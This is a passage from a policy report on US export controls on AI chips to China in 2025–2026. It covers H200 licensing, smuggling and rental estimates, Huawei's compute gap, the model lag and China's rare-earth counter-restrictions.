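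Suspending the rule was also a different kind of concession from allowing a chip sale. Officials disagreed about how dangerous the H20 was, but nobody argued that the subsidiaries of listed companies had become safer by November 2025. BIS gave up a means of enforcing its own list because China could interrupt supplies that American factories needed. The suspension now ends on 10 January 2027, so Washington will soon be able to bargain with the rule again.

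### The H200 goes on sale

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25%. This went further than the release of the H20, which had restored sales of a chip that China was buying until April 2025. The H200's total processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's, and Chinese companies had not been able to legally buy a chip that fast since the October 2023 rules.

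The government collects the money through an import tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and Nvidia brings them into the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, before sending them on to China. Taxing the chips as imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. This route also helps to explain why the January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review only to chips that leave from the United States.

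Reuters traces the decision to Trump's summit with Xi and to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It mentions no particular Chinese concession in return. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

Beijing then restricted purchases of the H200 much as it had those of the H20, though less completely. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a report in The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the two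 companies received the first deliveries, but that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the stockpile amounted to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total computing capacity.

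The size of the stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to 25 October, the company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of its "Hopper" generation of chips, which includes the H200. If those sales had covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. Chinese companies were ordering a much weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a list price of around $11,700. Even at that price, $2.4 billion buys only about 205,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold the rest in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or Reuters' two sources may have overestimated. The tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would be about $600 million, far more than the H20 payment could have raised.

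### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had none in its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Huang had resigned the week before over allegations that included a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped to smuggle Nvidia products to China, which the company denies. BIS had issued its rule on remote access on 16 November. Beijing was also still holding back hundreds of thousands of chips, which would be reason enough for a supplier to stop sending more. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke more generally of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling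 AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), via Bloomberg. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk.

The board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang on 23 November. According to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the board said that information from the US government had left it confident that he posed no security risk. His return did not immediately restart the trade. A week later, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, described Chinese companies revising their plans because of the halt.

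In early December, BIS would still consider H200 applications, but Nvidia was not shipping the chips and Beijing was not admitting them in large volumes. Congress was moving to limit what a president could offer. At a Senate banking committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asking why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of security.

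Scott also cleared three export control bills for the annual defence bill. By 9 December they were in the House's final text, and Congress was expected to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, and the Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

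The bill would not change the rules for the older H200, which Washington still allows to be sold case by case, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The ban on Blackwell matters because the chip nearly became part of trade talks before. Trump said ahead of his October 2025 meeting with Xi that they would discuss it, and afterwards that they had not. Nvidia also has less influence in Congress than it did in 2025, when, with White House support, it had the Gain AI Act removed from the defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones.

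### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that selling chips to China gives the United States influence because Chinese developers then build on American technology. On a podcast in April 2026, he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By December he was warning that restrictions would give Huawei a protected home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, supports keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military but considers losing the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

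The mechanism is plausible. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's platform, CUDA, and have to rework much of it before it runs well on a Huawei chip. The more they write, the harder it is to switch, as with the hubs that Farrell and Newman describe. Each Nvidia sale also deprives Huawei of revenue and experience.

Chinese companies behaved much as Huang would predict. By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing's limits account for part of that increase, but companies willing to pay it clearly did not regard domestic chips as equivalent. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weak enough to comply with the export rules. At sticker prices, those orders were worth over $35 billion, more than fourteen times Nvidia's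 licensed Hopper sales for the quarter.

The regulators, who control imports, behaved quite differently. They admitted some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. Tao quotes a Chinese analyst who says that chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, can already handle many inference tasks. China could use American chips where it had no good substitute while protecting a market for its own designers to grow in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had pointed out in February, before most of this happened, that Beijing could approve imports selectively or make them conditional on buying Chinese alternatives.

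Huang's side can fairly reply that Washington stopped H20 sales without warning in April 2025, so Chinese regulators would be foolish to let the country rely on the next American chip. Because the events of 2026 followed a ban, they can't show what steady sales since 2022 would have done. Chinese companies did buy billions of dollars' worth of H20s while they could. But Bresnick's view that Beijing will look for substitutes whatever Washington does fits Beijing's conduct in 2026 better than the dependence argument does.

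A halt in sales may also speed up the search for substitutes. Another analyst in Tao's article, Ma Jihua, expects a long interruption to push companies towards domestic chips for inference. A state newspaper has reason to print this claim, but it is consistent with what Huang says. A third analyst, Xiang Ligang, concedes that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for some time.

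Supporters also argue that Chinese revenue pays for American research. The licensed sales, at $2.4 billion, were too small to matter much to Nvidia. They were only about 4% of even the $57 billion in total revenue it earned in the same quarter of 2025. The RTX orders would bring in far more if Nvidia fills them.

Washington got rare earths moving again in the summer of 2025 and later got Beijing to suspend its October controls, but both concessions only restored what Beijing had begun to withhold that year. The H200 seems to have been a poor offer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted relief from the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese designers need for their own AI chips. A government trying to build up Huawei would naturally prefer the memory to a finished product from Huawei's main competitor.

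### The cost of bargaining

Opponents of the sales base their case on China's shortage of compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, says that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. If Beijing had let in the Hong Kong stockpile, Chinese companies would have gained computing capacity comparable to a leading American developer's. The Institute for Security and Technology thought the licence conditions would be hard to audit or enforce once the chips were in China. Most of the chips stayed out because Beijing refused them. An American policy that relies on Chinese officials to limit the damage could fail as soon as those officials change their minds, and prices on the unofficial market show that Chinese companies want them to allow the imports.

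The other objection is that such deals may teach Beijing that export controls are negotiable. Carnegie Endowment (2025) foresaw in May 2025, when the Trump administration was replacing the AI Diffusion Rule, that the administration might use chip exports as leverage in "bilateral horse-trading". By November, Beijing had seen Washington allow H20 sales in connection with one agreement on rare earths and suspend the affiliates rule in another. Chinese leaders have not said what they concluded, so the evidence is circumstantial, but they probably drew some lesson from these concessions.

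However, Washington has not treated every control as negotiable. It issued the remote-access rule in November 2026 while the truce on rare earths was still in force, and China's Commerce Ministry objected the next day. On 29 November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Beijing can reasonably expect to win delays and exceptions, particularly when it can withhold rare earths, but it has not been able to negotiate an end to the controls as a whole.

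Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a short comment from the London research institute, objects on different grounds. It argues that chips are not a lasting chokepoint, because smugglers move them, developers find ways to do more with less computing power, and small models are often good enough. It also criticises Washington for inconsistency, with Trump relaxing controls while Congress tries to tighten them, which makes it hard for companies and governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The record since April 2025 supports this criticism well. The chokepoint argument is less useful to opponents of bargaining, because if chip controls are losing their value, Washington has good reason to trade them now, while China will still give something in return. Their value had not fallen very far by October 2026, when servers with Nvidia's newer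 Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally import, were on offer in China for more than 20 million yuan each.

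## How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI and military computing

In October 2026, dealers in China were offering Blackwell servers that someone had brought in by evading American export rules. The controls have therefore withheld less computing power than their text implies. The size of the gap depends on how many chips smugglers have brought into China and how many chips Chinese companies rent in other countries, and both numbers are hard to estimate.

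### Smuggled chips

Chinese law does not stop dealers from selling chips smuggled out of other countries, so they advertise openly and some talk to journalists. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist used news reports about these dealers to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024, in a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each appeared to sell in a year, which gave about 140,000. Their range is very wide because dealers' sales vary so much. Some told reporters they had a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000.

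Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) repeats that calculation and adds a second estimate, based on public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips were diverted to China. The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for roughly nine-tenths of them. The paper then adjusts the total for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling.

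The adjustment for unnoticed smuggling affects the estimate most. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and officials detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling. Its middle guess is 25%, partly because investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud at about that rate. If every allegation on the list were true, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents at an 80% detection rate and 2.8 million at a 10% rate.

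Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made a further estimate by carrying the CNAS figure forward through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

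These figures are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI adopted its method of counting dealers. By Epoch AI's central estimate, about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled, and at the top of its range, most of it would have been.

SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks the chip industry for paying clients, gives a higher figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. An H100 with its share of a server draws about 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 about 1.8, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.15 million H100s or 830,000 B200s. A B200 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so the total could be anywhere from 1.1 million to 2 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix. Tom's Hardware's *Mass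 smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gets a larger number of chips from the same figure by assuming that each draws about a kilowatt. SemiAnalysis's total also includes most of 2026, which Epoch AI's does not, so both could be right.

Courts have confirmed very little of this. In the largest American prosecution, the Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of steering $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent them on to China through brokers. Prosecutors give a firm value for the servers that arrived only for April and May 2025, when it was $510 million. They infer much of the rest from the fact that the front company had nowhere to store or use what it bought. In a smaller case, a plea deal with a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s, which is among the best-established numbers in Epoch AI's list but less than 1% of the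 total.

Trade records provide direct evidence on a similarly small scale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, but C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so any mislabelled shipments would be missing.

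### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The shipments contained at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI includes Megaspeed in its list solely because of this gap of about 50,000 chips, and its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

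ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in the investigation. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia.

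Yet Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the listing had stalled for months although Bessent and others wanted it. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump is right, the trade truce weakened enforcement as well as licensing. House Democrats have asked for records on whether Nvidia's contacts with investigators affected the case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Justice Department alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials in its statement.

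### Chips rented abroad

Much of Megaspeed's known business was probably legal. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which American rules generally allowed until the remote-access rule of November 2026. The smuggling estimates leave out these chips because they never enter China. Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026).

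The US government also lacked a good count of the rented chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was still working out how Chinese developers obtained them. The review followed the Beijing company Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, a model that drew attention to the gap in the rules.

Rhodium Group's scenarios imply a similar proportion. It estimates that the United States would have about six times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027 without stricter enforcement, and twelve times as much if Washington stopped smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdrew the H200 licences. Doubling the ratio this way means Chinese companies would lose about half of the computing power they could otherwise use.

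Chip rental and chip smuggling need different remedies. A rented chip stays in a third country, and its owner needs American goodwill to buy the next generation of chips. Nobody can recall a smuggled server from China, which is one reason Congress wants chips that report their location.

### The gap in computing power

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on and around each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. Moving fans and a plume of vapour helped them tell which buildings were running. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were in the racks.

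The estimate for Horinger was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100s, though the margin of error is large (36,000 to 141,000). Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Horinger seems to be limited by its supply of chips rather than by electricity. Its working buildings draw about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.3 for an actual H100. China has enough power to run weaker chips in larger numbers, and Huawei links hundreds of them into a single system to compensate for their slower speed. But this approach requires more chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

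Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, most of them far more powerful, so Huawei's output of computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap at roughly 25 times.

| Comparison, 2026 | China | United States | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
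| AI chips made | Huawei: 1.5 million | Nvidia: 5.9 million | 4 |
| Computing power of those chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents | 25 |
| Large single sites | Horinger: 81,000 H100-equivalents | Colossus 2: 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 14 |

The gap between the two countries as a whole is smaller than a comparison with Huawei's output implies. Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, puts the American advantage at about seven times, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine. Chinese companies still run American chips they bought legally, including about $18 billion worth of H20s, as well as chips they smuggled or rented. Nvidia also sells worldwide, while Huawei keeps its chips in China. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reports that Huawei has given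 up on selling them abroad for now.

High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Epoch AI estimates that about 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Another 430,000 use Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the American ban of December 2024 or memory smuggled in during 2025, and a further 80,000 use other smuggled memory. That leaves about 240,000 chips, or one in six, with high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

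The processors are also a problem. SMIC makes them without EUV machines, so it has to use several exposures to make the finest patterns, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. A single defect can spoil a whole piece of silicon, and larger pieces are more likely to contain one. Many of the processors in Huawei's 910C reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, and it reduced each of the chip's two pieces of silicon from about 665 square millimetres to about 400.

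As a result, Huawei's new chip calculates more slowly than its old one. Cottier and Bye rate the 910C at about three-quarters of an H100's speed, while the Ascend 950 reaches about half. This is the clearest sign that the controls have held back Chinese hardware, because a company with plenty of money, a protected market and more orders than it can fill would not choose to make a slower chip. The 950 has other advantages, such as support for number formats with fewer bits, which suit inference, but these will not let Huawei match the H100's successors.

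Some accounts exaggerate how far Huawei's chip output trails Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, such an increase would take Huawei well past Nvidia. The council more plausibly calculates that legal sales of three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

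### The gap in models

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in data centres. The usual measure of the lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's test score. By that measure, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available American model on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in October for hacking and computer defence. Dan Wang estimates the overall lag at six to nine months, and a group of US senators cited the same range in November.

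The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, which combine several well-known benchmarks that all developers have an incentive to do well on. Comparing published models also leaves out those that American companies have built but not yet released. For both reasons, three months is probably closer to the low end of the plausible range for the true lag than to the middle.

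The controls may affect the pace of Chinese model releases more than the quality of the models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas chips. If each new Moonshot model arrived three months behind the best American one and American progress continued steadily, the gap would grow to nine months before the next release with releases six months apart, or fifteen months with releases a year apart.

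This is second-hand evidence of one company's private forecast about a complete loss of access, which has not yet happened. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a milder forecast, a lag of up to nine months. The first good evidence will come from models that Chinese developers release after February 2027, when the grace period for existing data centres ends.

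### Why a large compute gap leaves a small model gap

Each improvement in a model tends to require multiplying the computing power behind it, rather than adding a fixed amount. A country with a seventh of its rival's computing power is therefore a few improvements behind, and its developers can make up some of them through better engineering.

Chinese companies have worked hard on that engineering. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan described several of their methods. Many of their models have a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them for each word, so they get much of the quality of a large model at the running cost of a smaller one. DeepSeek has found a way for a model to use less computation when deciding which earlier parts of a text matter to the next word, and Moonshot has a different method that handles texts of up to a million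 word fragments. Necessity is a likely reason for this work, though any company that pays for its own chips would want the savings.

Efficiency alone cannot explain why the gap stays small, because American developers can use the same methods and have more chips to run them on. Publication helps followers more than the leader, because a company that starts from a published method can skip the failed experiments behind it, while the leader has to run most of its own. DeepSeek, for example, published its attention method, and the Chinese developer Z.ai has since adopted it.

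Distillation gives the follower another advantage. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) calls this a new challenge to the chip restrictions and reports that US officials have warned that some forms of it may violate intellectual property protections. Distillation works best for catching up because it needs a better model to copy from. American companies are now trying to prevent it.

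The model gap also reflects only the best model on each side, and training one model uses a small share of a country's chips. If Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's, Horinger could supply the chip-hours for DeepSeek's V3 training run in about a day and a half. Huawei's chips are less efficient, and the leading models of 2026 need far more computing than V3 did, but a country with millions of H100-equivalents can still gather enough chips for a few large projects.

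China will struggle more to serve hundreds of millions of users, because every answer uses computing power. The chip shortage is most visible here, in the high prices on the unofficial market and in Huawei's decision to keep its products in China. In 2025 SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's models still produced most of their output on Western hardware.

Chinese developers have partly avoided this limit by giving their models away. Anyone can download the parameters and run them, and foreign cloud companies run them on American chips, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. People abroad can therefore use Chinese models without using China's scarce computing power. The developers earn less than they would from selling access themselves, which leaves them less money for the next model.

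The small gap between US and Chinese models may widen. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly substitutes for staff, because a company with nine times the chips can run many more automated researchers and experiments. According to Rhodium Group, the main disagreement behind the policy debate is whether AI will develop this way. Anthropic and other supporters of stricter controls think models able to build their own successors could give the leader a decisive advantage. Huang expects more ordinary development, in which controls mostly push China towards self-reliance. The small gap in 2026 is consistent with both views because AI does not yet run the whole research process.

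### What the Chinese military needs

The PLA's purchasing documents, which Bresnick used as evidence of its interest in American chips, also show how it buys AI. Many of the contracts are small and have short deadlines. Bresnick takes this to mean that the PLA is trying many applications cheaply to find out which work. The requests include drone swarms, robotic dogs, algorithms for targeting satellites, and sensor networks that might track American submarines.

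Many of these systems need very little computing power in the field. A drone that recognises a vehicle runs a small image model on an onboard chip powered by a battery. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a module for robots and drones that draws at most 60 watts, has a total processing performance of about 1,100 by the method in the export rules, which is below every threshold in 3A090. Training the image model takes more computing power, but only a tiny fraction of what training a large language model requires.

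Other uses need much more. Bresnick lists combining data from many sensors, training and running language models, and software that advises commanders. The PLA may especially want the advisory software, because Chinese strategists worry that its officers lack experience and could be too slow in a fast-moving war. They want it for planning, following events and predicting what an opponent will do. Such a system would have to serve many headquarters at once and keep working under attack, which multiplies the number of chips it needs.

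A small number of chips can run a large model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold the model and serve a fair number of users. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips is a very small number for a commercial AI company, but it is enough to fill seven eight-chip servers.

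Export controls are badly suited to stopping purchases this small. They can raise prices and cause delays, and they make it difficult for the PLA to build its own large data centre from American parts. But they cannot plausibly keep a few hundred chips out of a country that has obtained several hundred thousand illegally.

The controls probably affect the PLA more through the quality of the models it can get. As Bresnick notes, American chips help the PLA whenever a Chinese company uses them to train a model that the military then adopts. DeepSeek publishes its models, so the PLA can obtain them without any special arrangement. Washington therefore has to slow civilian developers too if it wants to deny the PLA better models.

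Nobody has publicly shown how much the controls have weakened the PLA. Bresnick describes them as a way to give the Pentagon time to adapt.

### What China would have done without the controls

The effect of the controls can only be judged against what China would have achieved if it had been free to buy what it wanted. Even then, it would have had less computing power than the United States. Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, are short of money as well as chips, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025 alone.

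The comparison overstates the importance of money, because Alibaba's budget reflects which chips it can buy. A company that cannot get the best chips has less reason to plan large data centres. Chinese companies' large orders for the weak RTX Pro 5500 suggest that they would have spent heavily on better chips. Some of the sevenfold gap would exist without the controls, but probably not most of it.

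It is also too early to judge the controls from China's models. Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and the H20 until April 2025. They used smuggled and rented chips throughout. The developers of China's 2026 models therefore had considerable access to American hardware, so those models are weak evidence of what China could do without it.

The effects on Huawei's supply chain are easier to attribute to export controls. Huawei used Samsung's memory and TSMC's processors when it could get them, and its chips became slower when it had to use substitutes. The 2022 rules are not the only cause, since Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and the Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

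Huang and other critics accept that the controls hurt China at first but argue that they are creating a stronger competitor. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports on research that reached this conclusion and found that Chinese companies had benefited. Farrell and Newman describe the same mechanism, which here would benefit Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. Chinese chips have improved in ways that fit this account. Bresnick mentions that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has trained a model on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China examines Meituan's claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

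Two facts are evidence against the stronger version of the argument, that the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. China set up its main state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first major controls, and it limited H200 imports in 2026.

The controls have pushed private companies towards domestic chips, although many still avoid them when they can. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek delayed a model because it was using Huawei chips, and Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Companies that have no alternative report the faults and write the missing tools, which helps later users. The Chinese government could have subsidised chip factories without the controls, but it would have found it much harder to persuade Alibaba and ByteDance to buy the chips.

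Whether this outweighs the damage depends on how fast production grows. Chinese factories are quickly expanding their output of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but it also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Rhodium Group finds that the American lead in computing power in 2030 could be five to seventeen times with strict controls, depending mainly on how well China's own chip production goes, and three to five times with looser ones. Even if China's factories do well, Rhodium Group expects strict controls to leave China further behind in 2030 than loose ones would. That forecast counts against Huang's argument, but it ends in 2030, about when a Chinese industry built under pressure might begin to show results.

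## China's counter-restrictions and the defence supply chain

China can retaliate against US export controls by withholding minerals, though not advanced chips, which it is trying to buy. Chinese companies produce nearly all the world's gallium and refine about 90% of the world's rare earths, and American radars, missiles and fighter jets need both. Since 2023 Beijing has built a licensing system for these materials, copying much of it from the American rules. It has suspended some of the restrictions during trade talks, but its ban on supplying the US military has been in force since December 2024.

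### Gallium, rare earths and military buyers

China's Export Control Law of 2020 lets the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) require licences for dual-use goods, much as BIS does. MOFCOM first used the law in the chip dispute in August 2023, when it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in the transmitters of modern military radars and germanium in infrared lenses. The US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) puts China's share of world production of primary low-purity gallium at 99%.

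A licence requirement can hurt buyers even if officials refuse very few applications. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025) reports that the price of gallium within China rose 58% between June 2023 and June 2024, from $240 to $380 a kilogram. Exporters needed a committed end use for every shipment, so traders abroad struggled to rebuild their stocks.

MOFCOM went further on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Its *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) banned all dual-use exports to US military users or for military uses. It also banned, "in principle", exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as industrial diamond, to any American buyer. Anyone in any country who passed such goods on to an American became liable under Chinese law. Thomson Reuters notes that no earlier Chinese export rules had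 banned re-exports this broadly.

The ban, like the American chip controls, did not stop all shipments. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so much of the imported material was probably Chinese.

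On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 18 of 2025* (2025) added export licence requirements for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirements cover exports to every country, so European and Japanese carmakers had to wait for licences too. In May, China exported about three-quarters fewer rare-earth magnets than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for about a week. Finished electronic products that contain the magnets need no licence, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A foreign company can therefore avoid the delay by buying complete motors from China instead of magnets, but this shifts business to Chinese motor makers.

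### How Notice 61 copies the American rules

The rules of 9 October 2025 were much broader. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required companies outside China to get Chinese permission before shipping certain goods from one foreign country to another. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, finds that the notice's scope closely follows the section of the American export regulations that defines which items they cover.

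| Feature | American rules | Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made goods with controlled content | Covered above a share of value, usually 25% | Covered if Chinese rare earths make up 0.1% or more of value |
| Foreign-made goods using controlled technology | Foreign direct product rule | Rare-earth goods made with Chinese refining, magnet-making or related technology |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Affiliates rule, from 50% ownership (suspended) | From 50% ownership |
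| Advanced processors | 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer | 14-nanometre generation or finer |
| Assurances along the supply chain | Voluntary model certificate | Compulsory declaration to the next buyer |

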